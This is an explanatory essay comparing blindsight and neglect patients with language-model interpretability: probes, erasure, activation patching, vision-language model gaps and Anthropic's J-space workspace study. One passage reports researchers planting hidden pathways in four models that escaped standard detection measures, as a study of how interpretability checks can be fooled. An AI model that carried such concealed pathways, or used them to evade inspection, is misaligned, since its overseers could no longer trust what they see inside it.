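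Derrien and colleagues favour a spectrum, placing patients along three dimensions: feeling that something is there, telling stimuli apart and having a visual sensation. They think one person can move along these dimensions as the task and stimulus change. This describes the variety of patients well, but a patient's position doesn't identify the underlying cause, because a missing connection, a weak signal and a cautious criterion could each produce the same scores.

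*Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, a study from December 2025, gives some idea of how often different measures diverge. In six of eight patients with blindness caused by brain damage, task performance, spoken reports and involuntary eye responses all agreed. Three of these patients showed all three in the blind field, and the other three showed none. Another patient, P8, reported seeing the stimuli and his pupils responded, but he did badly at the task because he couldn't tell red from grey. His difficulty was with one feature, so his case gives no reason to think that a content had failed to reach a consumer.

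The remaining patient, P5, blinked less and made fewer of the tiny eye movements that people make while looking steadily at something after a stimulus appeared in her blind field. Both changes closely matched those in her sighted field in size and timing, yet she rarely reported anything. A faint signal is unlikely to explain why she reported so little, since her eye response was of normal strength. But the response is involuntary, and a reflex can operate without the workspace. P5 would be a candidate for partial broadcast only if she could also use the stimulus in something she did on purpose.

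## Model states that a probe can read but the model does not use

Researchers could tell from P5's eye movements that her brain had registered stimuli she rarely reported. Researchers can also look inside a language model, a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word, and find information that is missing from its answers. Unlike people who study patients, they can read every number in the network and change any of them, so they can check whether that information affects what the model does.

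### What a probe measures

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, every word or part of a word has its own list of numbers, called an activation. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from these activations. The model itself stays the same. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

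$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

For a yes/no property, the probe answers "yes" when $s$ is above zero.

Suppose a model classifies the shape in a picture, and its activations are only two numbers. It outputs "square" when the first number is positive and "circle" when that number is negative.

| Picture | Activation | Model's answer | Colour according to the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (2, 1) | Square | Red |
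| Red circle | (−2, 1) | Circle | Red |
| Blue square | (2, −1) | Square | Blue |
| Blue circle | (−2, −1) | Circle | Blue |

A probe with weights of 0 and 1 and no constant reads the colour from the activation correctly every time. But changing the activation's second number from 1 to −1 does not change the model's answer, so the model does not use the colour.

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they decode what a person is looking at from a brain scan. They usually treat information they can decode from a pattern of neural activity as strong evidence of what the pattern represents. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) calls this assumption the "decoder's dictum" and argues that it is false. A computer can pick out a difference between two patterns even if no other part of the brain responds to it. For example, the Cogitate researchers could tell faces from objects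 using prefrontal activity, but this doesn't show that the prefrontal cortex used the information.

A probe may also succeed because the probe itself has learned the task. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested for this by giving every word a random label, which a probe could predict only by memorising words. On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2 per cent accuracy and the random labels with 71.2 per cent. A more complex probe scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, so its success with parts of speech is weaker evidence about what ELMo represents.

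*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that control tasks, which assign each word a random label, are too unlike real language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still presents control tasks as a baseline for judging a probe. Even a probe that passes this check shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

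### Four states of information

A system can use a piece of information without being able to report it, or be able to report it without using it, so there are four possible states in any task.

| State | Effect of changing the information | Closest comparison among the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Readable only by an outside probe | None | Brain responses to unrecognised faces, if they influence nothing else |
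| Used but not reportable | Behaviour changes | The width of a block that DF grasps |
| Reportable but idle in the present task | None in this task | The colour of that block |
| Reportable and in use | Behaviour changes | The politicians' faces that PV could name after a prompt |

It is very hard to show that a patient's brain holds information it does not use, because researchers would have to rule out effects on tests that nobody has tried. PH's knowledge of faces would have seemed unused until researchers measured how faces affected his responses to names.

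Information that a patient can report may go unused because the task doesn't need it or because something has gone wrong. DF can see a block's colour, but colour doesn't help her set her grip. A patient with optic ataxia can report an object's position but doesn't use that information when reaching for the object, even though it would help.

GY's visual information affects where he points, what he guesses and where he attends, without anyone reading it from his brain. Blindsight is therefore a poor match for a probe finding information that is missing from a model's answers, and it fits the second state better than the first. "Use" here means having an effect, whether or not the effect is helpful. In the exclusion task, for example, the pattern's location influenced GY's answers by making them wrong.

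Even the second state fits only if GY really can't report the information. If Phillips is right that GY sees faintly but is reluctant to call it seeing, then GY can report at least some of the information and is using it.

The second state takes a different form in a language model, because the model does almost nothing except produce text. Information in this state would shape the text, but the model could not describe that information when asked. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, much of a model's processing is automatic in roughly this way.

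### Erasing information

A researcher can test whether a model uses a property by removing it from the model's activations and seeing what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested BERT this way. BERT is a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, removed the directions the probe relied on, and trained another probe on the remaining activations. They repeated this until a probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common answer. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions.

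| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest answer | Word prediction before removal | After random removal | After erasing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a word starts a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Part of speech, 12 kinds | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Grammatical relation, 41 kinds | 76.0% | 11.4% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% |

A probe could easily detect where phrases began, but erasing this information did no harm to BERT's predictions. Erasing part-of-speech information did far more harm than removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT used it. The evidence is weaker for grammatical relations, which Elazar and colleagues also concluded were important. Erasing them required removing 738 directions, nearly everything in the activation, and removing random directions did almost as much damage.

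The result for phrases applies only to the last stage of BERT, which may have used the information earlier. It also depends on the task, because the input in that experiment included the words BERT had to predict. When those words were hidden, erasing information about where phrases start reduced accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, compared with about 0.3 for erasing information at random.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) notes that an erasure has to be complete and selective, removing all of the target property and nothing else. If it is incomplete, information that the model uses can look unused. Suppose the activations in the shape example had a third number that also recorded colour, and the model used this copy to answer questions about colour. A probe could read the second number perfectly, but changing that number would not affect the model's answers.

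*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can be equally accurate while relying on different directions. In any limited sample, even a direction that the network does not use will correlate slightly with the property by chance. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that probes with no limit on their weights relied on such directions, so they read the property well, but changing the activation along those directions did not have the expected effect. In the same paper, ridge regression, which penalises large weights, mostly found directions along which changes did have the expected effect. When an intervention based on a probe has no effect, the fault may therefore lie in the probe.

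### Replacing an activation

Activation patching takes an activation from one run of a model and puts it into another. A model given "The keys near the cabinet" should continue with "are", and one given "The key near the cabinet" should continue with "is". A researcher can replace the activation at "key" with the one at "keys". If the model now gives "are" a higher probability than "is", something in that activation affects which verb the model predicts.

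Let $D$ be the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". The proportion of the difference that the patch restores is:

$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{key}}}{D_{\text{keys}} - D_{\text{key}}}$$

If $D$ is −3 for "key", 3 for "keys" and 1.5 after the patch, the patch has restored 75 per cent of the difference. But the two activations may differ in other ways, so the researcher needs control patches of unrelated information.

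Patching can also put the model into a state that never normally occurs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with a circle of radius 1 that contains all natural activations, including (1, 0) and (0, 1). Copying the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues found that common methods of intervention often move activations outside their natural range. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But it can also activate a pathway that the model never normally uses, and that pathway may happen to produce the expected answer.

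Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how well researchers could detect this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways did nothing on ordinary test prompts, but an intervention could activate them. By switching the pathways off, Liu and Chen could tell which of their 1.4 million interventions had succeeded only because of the pathways. The two most common measures of how unnatural an activation looked were poor at identifying these false successes. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", they did worse than chance in every model.

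The problem was worst when a computer searched for the direction that best changed the model's answer. On the pronoun task, when the more easily detectable kinds of pathway were in place, 81 to 100 per cent of the search's successes came mostly from the pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, almost no successful interventions depended on individual units leaving their normal range. In the newer Qwen2.5-7B, also unmodified, about 30 per cent of successes on the "is" or "are" task depended on this, but only when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions where the genuine signal was likely to be. These figures may be too low, because their check can miss pathways whose units each stay within their normal range.

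Erasure can therefore miss information that the model uses, and patching can make it seem that the model uses information it does not. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking that patching restores the behaviour, that removing the information destroys it, and that the effect carries over to new examples.

### Visual features that do not reach the answer

A vision-language model joins an image encoder to a language model, so that people can ask questions about a picture. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared what they could read directly from an encoder with the answers of the whole model. They also replaced the picture with a blank one to see how the model answered without visual information. These are the results for an encoder called DINOv2:

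| Task | Number of options | Direct readout | Whole model | Whole model, blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the same point in another view of a scene | 4 | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Find the matching part of a similar object | 4 | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Find a part with the same function | 4 | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Choose the closer of two objects | 2 | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Choose the picture in a matching style | 2 | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |

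This result is almost the reverse of blindsight, because the questions were multiple-choice. Patients with blindsight do well when they have to choose between answers, while these models often did no better with the picture than without it. The fact that some scores were below chance isn't evidence of the kind of influence that produced GY's errors. On the function task, the model scored just as far below chance with a blank picture, so it probably favoured certain answer letters whatever it was shown.

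The direct readout had an advantage over the language model. For the matching tasks, Fu and colleagues compared the encoder's activations at the marked points and chose the most similar pair, whereas the language model had to work out from the question which points to compare. The readout therefore shows what information is available to someone who already knows how to do the task.

Fu and colleagues tested where the failure arose. The visual information generally stayed readable through the layers of the language model, though for some tasks it fell sharply in the last layer. Tuning the prompt on 1,000 training examples helped only a little. They then separately trained the encoder, the language model and the part that connects them, each on 5,000 examples and with the same number of trainable parameters. Training the language model helped most on most tasks, so its use of the visual information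 was probably the main limit.

Some failures do come from lost information. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, found that an encoder trained further as part of a vision-language model held less visual information than the original. They also report that on a third of the questions about artistic style, the right information was present in the language model but did not reach its answer. Part of that third may be due to chance, because with two options, a readout that guessed would be right on half of the questions the model got wrong.

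A gap between what a probe can read and what the model answers doesn't necessarily mean that a connection is missing. In *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026), a model had to say which dot a line segment pointed to. Its answers were off by an average of 4.2 or 5.6 dots, depending on the question, while a linear probe of its encoder was off by only 0.7. People with normal vision show a similar bias.

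Probing may also add a step that the model never takes. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies counting with pictures of stones on a board. A probe classifies each position as occupied or empty, and the researchers add up the occupied positions to get a "hidden number". If there are 40 stones, the hidden number is 39 and the model answers 30, they attribute an error of 1 to vision and 9 to language. This is a good way to locate the error, but it doesn't show that the model ever represented 39. The encoder may mark each stone without any part of the model adding them up.

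### Competition and integration

Other failures look more like the competition in extinction. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used pictures altered so that the number of things to count differed from the familiar number. When a Qwen model answered with the familiar number, a probe strongly favoured the true number at some intermediate layer in 49.8 per cent of cases for the smaller model and 62.5 per cent for the larger. In later layers, the familiar number became dominant. These percentages may be somewhat too high, because searching many layers gives the probe many chances to find a strong signal.

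Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, raised the accuracy of several families of models without training by highlighting the parts of a picture that contained the evidence. Similarly, neglect patients find lines on the left once they have erased those on the right. In both cases, the information could be used once it had less competition.

*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) describes vision-language models that may have information they can report but don't use. The models could often state each relevant fact when asked about it, but failed at a decision that required all the facts together. RJ, the patient who struggled with a jigsaw, had a similar difficulty. But a question about one fact directs the model to that fact, just as a cue directs a patient's attention to the left. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the fact was available while the model was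 trying to make the larger decision.

In at least some tasks, vision-language models use the visual information that a probe can read. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) tested four models on simple visual judgements, and all four did better than chance. Linear probes could recover the relevant information at every depth. When the researchers replaced an internal state with one from a different example, the model's scores tended to move towards that example's answer, especially when the replacement was in the early or middle layers.

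Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* that the language model can largely make up for weakened visual information. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) suggests that results differ so much between tasks because models do best when the thing they have to find has a clear name. A point to be matched between two surfaces usually has no name.

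### Facts that a model ranks correctly but does not state

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for a similar gap in factual knowledge. They asked three language models about 1,700 questions, such as who manufactured a product, and collected 1,000 sampled answers to each. They then scored every answer in several ways and measured knowledge as:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}$$

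One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gave eight pairs. The model's probability of producing the answer was higher for the correct one in three pairs. When the researchers asked the model whether each answer was true, its probability of replying "True" was higher for the correct one in five pairs. A linear probe of its activations scored the correct answer higher in all eight.

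Across the three models, the probe's $K$ was on average 40 per cent higher than that of the best measure based on the model's output. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. In 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

The model can report some of this knowledge if asked in the right way. In every comparison, asking the model whether an answer was true revealed more knowledge than measuring its probability of producing that answer. Similarly, a patient may say "nothing" but choose correctly between "vertical" and "horizontal". However, the patient has trouble reporting what is in front of him, while the model has trouble retrieving a fact.

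Bauer's patient is a closer comparison for the answers that the model never produced. His skin responded to the correct name for a face after someone read the name aloud. Similarly, the probe examined the model's activations after the model had processed both the question and a proposed answer. The probe's success shows that the model can register a correct answer when given one, but not that the answer was already present while the model was generating its own.

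The comparison also favours the probe, because it learned from labelled examples while the model received no training in judging its answers. Gekhman and colleagues did not intervene on the information, so their results do not establish whether the model uses it for anything. They did show that an outside system could use it, since picking the answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent.

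In one condition of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model had to choose the right value from about 50 candidates. When it chose wrongly, a probe of its last layer found the right value 74 per cent of the time, about 37 times the chance rate. The paper describes the value as present but not used.

But *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) shows that information can reach a model's output scores without changing its answer. Suppose a model always gives "red" a score of 5, and gives "blue" a score of 4 when blue is correct and 1 when it isn't. The model will always answer "red", but anyone who sees both scores can tell which answer is right. A probe of the last layer would identify the right answer every time the model made a mistake, even though no information had been lost before the scores.

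A model can answer wrongly because it lost information or because it has a poor rule for choosing its output, which is the same problem raised by GY's cautious criterion for saying "yes". To separate the two, researchers can train one decoder on the last activation and another on the output scores, then compare them on the same trials. If the activation decoder is reliably better, some information was probably lost on the way to the output, though that loss may not have caused the model's mistakes. *What do your logits know?* (2026) addresses the related question of how much information survives into the output scores.

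## Reportable and automatic information in a language model

Decoding a language model's activations can reveal what information they contain, but not whether the model could put that information into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, looked for patterns of activity that make a model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. They called the set of these patterns the J-space, then tested, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tasks depend on it.

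### Finding what a model is disposed to say

A small change to a model's activation at one token (a word or part of a word) alters activations in later layers, both at that token and at the ones after it. A Jacobian is a table of such effects, showing how much each number in a later activation changes when each number in an earlier one changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues calculated Jacobians for a thousand stretches of ordinary text and averaged them:

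$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial z_s}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \quad (s \geq t)$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation in layer $\ell$ at token $t$, and $z_s$ is the activation in the last layer at token $s$, which is either the same token or a later one. The average covers all such pairs in all the texts.

The averaging matters because a concept can affect the output in ways specific to one sentence. When the model is asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has, activity for "spider" makes it more likely to say "8". Averaging over a thousand unrelated texts mostly cancels such effects and leaves a general tendency to say "spider".

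The model has a fixed matrix, $W_U$, that converts the last activation into a score for every token. Multiplying it by $J_\ell$ gives one direction in layer $\ell$, called a J-lens vector, for each token. Unlike a probe, this method finds a direction by its average effect on the model's output.

There are more J-lens vectors than numbers in an activation, so some combination of them could produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore count only combinations of a few vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. The J-space part of an activation is the closest match such a combination can give, and the rest lies outside the J-space.

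To test what a concept does, they exchange it for another:

$$c = V^{\dagger}h \qquad\qquad h_{\text{patched}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

The two columns of $V$ are the J-lens vectors for the two concepts. The entries of $c$ are the amounts of each concept in the activation, computed with $V^{\dagger}$, and $\sigma$ swaps them. If an activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", it ends up with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and the rest of the activation stays the same. After this swap, the model gave 6 as the number of legs of the animal that spins webs.

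### A small part of the signal with most of the effect

Most of what a model represents about a concept lies outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activation just before the model answered a request such as "Tell me about France" and subtracted the average activation for other concepts. Typically, 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in the resulting pattern lay in the J-space.

They then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped the pattern for its chosen item with the pattern for another. They did this with either the J-space part of the pattern or the remainder, and made both changes equally large. They ran a similar test on 90 two-step questions, in which the model has to work out an unstated concept before it can answer.

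| What the researchers exchanged | New item among the five likeliest reports | Two-step answer followed the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the pattern | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | No effect | 6% |

The result for reports follows partly from the method, because Gurnee and colleagues chose the J-lens vectors for their effect on the model's words. The two-step questions are a better test, since the unstated concept appears in neither the question nor the answer. In these tests, the J-space part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the pattern's variance, yet swapping it worked about twice as often as swapping the rest.

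Gurnee and colleagues infer from the last row that the remainder acts mainly by putting the new concept back into the J-space. This is plausible, but holding the J-space fixed also keeps the old concept there, which continues to make the old answer more likely. The remainder might influence the answer directly, but too weakly to overcome the old concept's effect.

A workspace should also make the same content available to many processes. When the researchers exchanged "France" for "China", the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent all changed to match. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, however, the exchange produced the expected answer only 76 times at normal strength and 101 times at double strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of the 48 trials with countries and none of the 48 with numbers.

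Exchanges mostly failed when the original concept had been only weakly present in the J-space, so there was little to exchange. These failures therefore don't clearly show partial broadcast, in which some consumers take their information from elsewhere. Each category also had its own four questions, so it is difficult to tell whether the failures came from the concepts or from the processes that had to use them.

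### Writing in Spanish and breaking lines

For eight prose passages, Gurnee and colleagues set several tasks that all depended on the passage's language, which the text never named. They then exchanged that language for another in the J-space while the model processed the question. These are the results for a Spanish passage when they exchanged "Spanish" for "French":

| Task | Normal answer | After the exchange |
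|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Yes | Yes |

Across the passages, the answers to the first four kinds of question changed to match the exchange on nearly every trial, while the outputs of the last two tasks hardly changed. The language's name was present in the J-space about equally often in every task, so during continuation it was reportable but had little effect on the output.

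The exchange did not alter the passage, so the model could continue it in Spanish by following the Spanish words. But the same words were there when the model had to name the language, and its answer still changed with the exchange. The two kinds of task therefore seem to use different sources of information, even if the passage offers an easy alternative source only for continuation.

The second experiment used text with line breaks at a regular width. To continue such text properly, a model has to keep track of line length. In 11 passages, Claude broke the lines at about the right place although almost no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the length of a line in one passage, numbers appeared at 20 places in the prompt and the model answered "46". Numbers appeared at even more places when the researchers asked for the first letter of the number, although the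 model had to output only "F".

Exchanging numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed these answers to "65" and "S", but did not move the line breaks. The unchanged line breaks add little evidence, because exchanging numbers that are absent from the J-space could hardly have an effect. The model's correct placement of the breaks without those numbers in the J-space is stronger evidence. But the count may have been in a form that the J-lens cannot detect, a possibility Gurnee and colleagues consider for the number exchanges that failed in the earlier experiment.

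They also found information that appeared almost only in the J-space. When they told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python, "python" became much more prominent in the J-space. A probe for Python that ignored the J-space barely responded, though it responded strongly to real Python code. When they gave the model a sentence in the past tense, a probe for tense responded strongly, but the word "past" was barely present in the J-space. Together, these results show a double dissociation between representing a property of the text and having the name of that property ready for use.

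In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. At the strongest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. The model could still classify the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and find an answer in a passage about as well as before. Performance on mathematics problems fell less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because it could read intermediate results from what it had written.

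Gurnee and colleagues describe tasks that survive without the J-space as automatic. They acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space, and suggest provisionally defining automatic processing in a language model as processing that doesn't depend on it. Under that definition, calling a task automatic doesn't explain why it survives.

### Avoiding a word and bridging a gap

These experiments include a counterpart to the exclusion task, in which GY named the location he was supposed to avoid. Claude received a sentence that implied a concept without naming it, such as a description of a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and had to name either the country described or a different one. The researchers used 63 items on which Claude normally did both reliably.

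Removing the implied concept's J-lens vector in late layers made the model less likely to produce the word under either instruction. Removing it in earlier layers barely affected naming but made the model about five times as likely to name the country it was supposed to avoid. Failures were rare to begin with, so the absolute increase may be small. General disruption does not explain the result, because an equally large change that removed the vector for another concept in the same category had a much smaller effect.

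This is one of the closest parallels with the patients, because the same information can prompt a word when the model lacks what it needs to suppress that word. It also looks more like partial broadcast than GY's case does, since one use of a concept survives and another fails. But the researchers removed the concept only from some layers. Naming may have relied on information outside the J-space that later re-entered it, in which case the two uses drew on the concept at different stages.

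Dehaene and Naccache proposed another test, based on trace conditioning, in which people have to connect two events separated by a gap. Jack Lindsey, who supervised the Anthropic study, suggested a version for Claude. In each sequence, the first word determines the last, with a varying number of distracting words in between. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". Dehaene and Naccache say that removing the J-space impaired the model's completions when the gap was longer but not when the two words were adjacent.

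They call these results preliminary and give no figures. A gap also places different demands on a transformer, the kind of network that Claude is, because its attention mechanism can retrieve activations from any earlier token. It does not have to keep "violin" active until the end. Longer sequences may simply be harder, because more words affect the prediction of the last one. A useful control would be an equally difficult task with no gap.

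### One fact in two formats

Gurnee and colleagues mention work by Bogdan and Lindsey on how models represent people and other entities in a text. A model can store the same information, such as a person's name or a trait, in one format while the text is about that person and in another after the subject changes. The model can use only the first format to answer explicit questions.

This suggests another explanation for failed reports, besides a missing consumer or a separate route. Two representations may carry the same fact, with only one of them available for report. A probe could then find the fact in the activations even though the model could not answer a question about it. Some of DF's behaviour may have a similar explanation, if the positions that guide her hand would be enough to work out a shape but are not in a form her judgement can use.

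The same possibility complicates the line-length experiment. Gurnee and colleagues think that a question about line length brings existing information into the J-space, but the model might instead make a second count to answer. Researchers could check by altering the activity that controls the line breaks and then asking for the length. If the reported number also changed, both tasks would probably depend on the same count.

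### How far the comparison with patients goes

Gurnee and colleagues compare the line-length result with blindsight because in both cases information guides behaviour but isn't in a reportable form. But Claude can report the length when asked. GY reports nothing even when he attends to the correct part of his blind field, and DF cannot judge a block's width however often she is asked. In this respect the model is more like a patient with neglect who can describe something on the left once a cue draws attention to it, or a healthy person who starts to notice a habitual movement.

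One of Anthropic's experiments more closely resembles an injury. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, then added a J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", while it processed the message. The model reported the implanted concept on 54 per cent of trials. The researchers then disabled some of its attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, choosing the 1 per cent in the relevant layers that were best at passing on J-space contents. Reports fell to 9 per cent, whereas disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads did not reduce them.

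The damage changed the model's most likely next token at only 5 per cent of positions in ordinary text, compared with 2 per cent after the random damage. This resembles a disconnection, in which content is present but cannot reach the process that reports it. To find out whether the broadcast had become partial, the researchers would have to test whether the same implanted concept still influenced other tasks that normally depend on the J-space. If it influenced only automatic tasks, a route outside the J-space would be the better explanation.

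Consumers are also harder to identify in a language model than in a patient. DF's spoken judgements and her grip depend on partly different brain areas and use different muscles, but everything Claude does comes out as text. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer has no clearly separate input modules like those in workspace theory. When a swap changes a report but not a continuation, it separates two tasks that may share much of the same machinery.

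### Assessments of the J-space as a workspace

Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery "a landmark in consciousness research". They think the J-space meets one of their two criteria for a conscious machine, global availability, and shows preliminary signs of the other, self-monitoring. They are impressed that the J-space emerged in training without anyone designing it, and think this suggests that a workspace may be a general solution to the problem of using information flexibly.

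They have reservations about how closely this workspace resembles the human one. The first version of the study did not show ignition, the all-or-none entry of a content into the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues then fed the model blends of two country names in ordinary sentences. In early layers, the activation changed gradually with the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it settled close to the activation for one country or the other.

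The theory predicts this kind of sharp change, but activation outside the J-space also became nearly all-or-none, somewhat later and less sharply. Any network that has to choose between two interpretations might behave like this, so the experiment does not show that contents compete for entry to a shared workspace.

Another concern was capacity, since about 25 J-lens vectors can be active at once, whereas people can usually hold three or four items in working memory. Many of the vectors stand for related words, however. When the model processed lists of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at a time, and only one or two in any single layer. When the model did mental arithmetic, the answer became prominent in the J-space in 95 per cent of trials, but in only 72 per cent when the model was also asked to hold a concept in mind. Dehaene and Naccache accept these results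 as evidence of limited capacity but say it is unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

They also point out that the J-space has no dedicated units, since its directions use the same units as everything else. In the brain, loops between distant areas keep a content active, but information passes through a transformer's layers in one direction. They suggest that successive layers may partly serve the same function as these loops, and that the model creates another kind of loop by writing text and then processing it. They add that Claude lacks a body and a lasting memory of events, which probably makes any sense of self it has very different from ours.

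The J-lens has limits that affect all these comparisons. It can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it detects "blackmail" only as the fragment "black". It lists concepts without showing how they relate, and the researchers can't make sense of some of its lists. They also don't know what causes information to enter the J-space. Information that seems to be outside the workspace may therefore be in a part of it that the J-lens misses.

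Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), says the results do not show whether Claude is conscious as people are or feels anything. Dehaene and Naccache expect critics to argue that the workspace theory of consciousness must be wrong if Claude has a workspace but no experience. They reply that the idea of an extra ingredient called experience will probably disappear as scientists explain more of the processing.

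Anthropic developed the model, ran the study and invited the commentary. Dehaene and Naccache developed the theory that the results appear to support, and they discussed the work with Lindsey while his team was still writing it up. These discussions improved the study by prompting new experiments, but they mean the commentary is not a fully independent review. Dehaene disclosed that he had used a Claude model to help with the commentary's first draft.

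According to the introduction to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, whose internal numbers anyone can download. Anthropic has released code that lets others apply the J-lens to such models. Larger versions of the language and line-length experiments would be especially useful, since the originals used only 8 and 11 passages.
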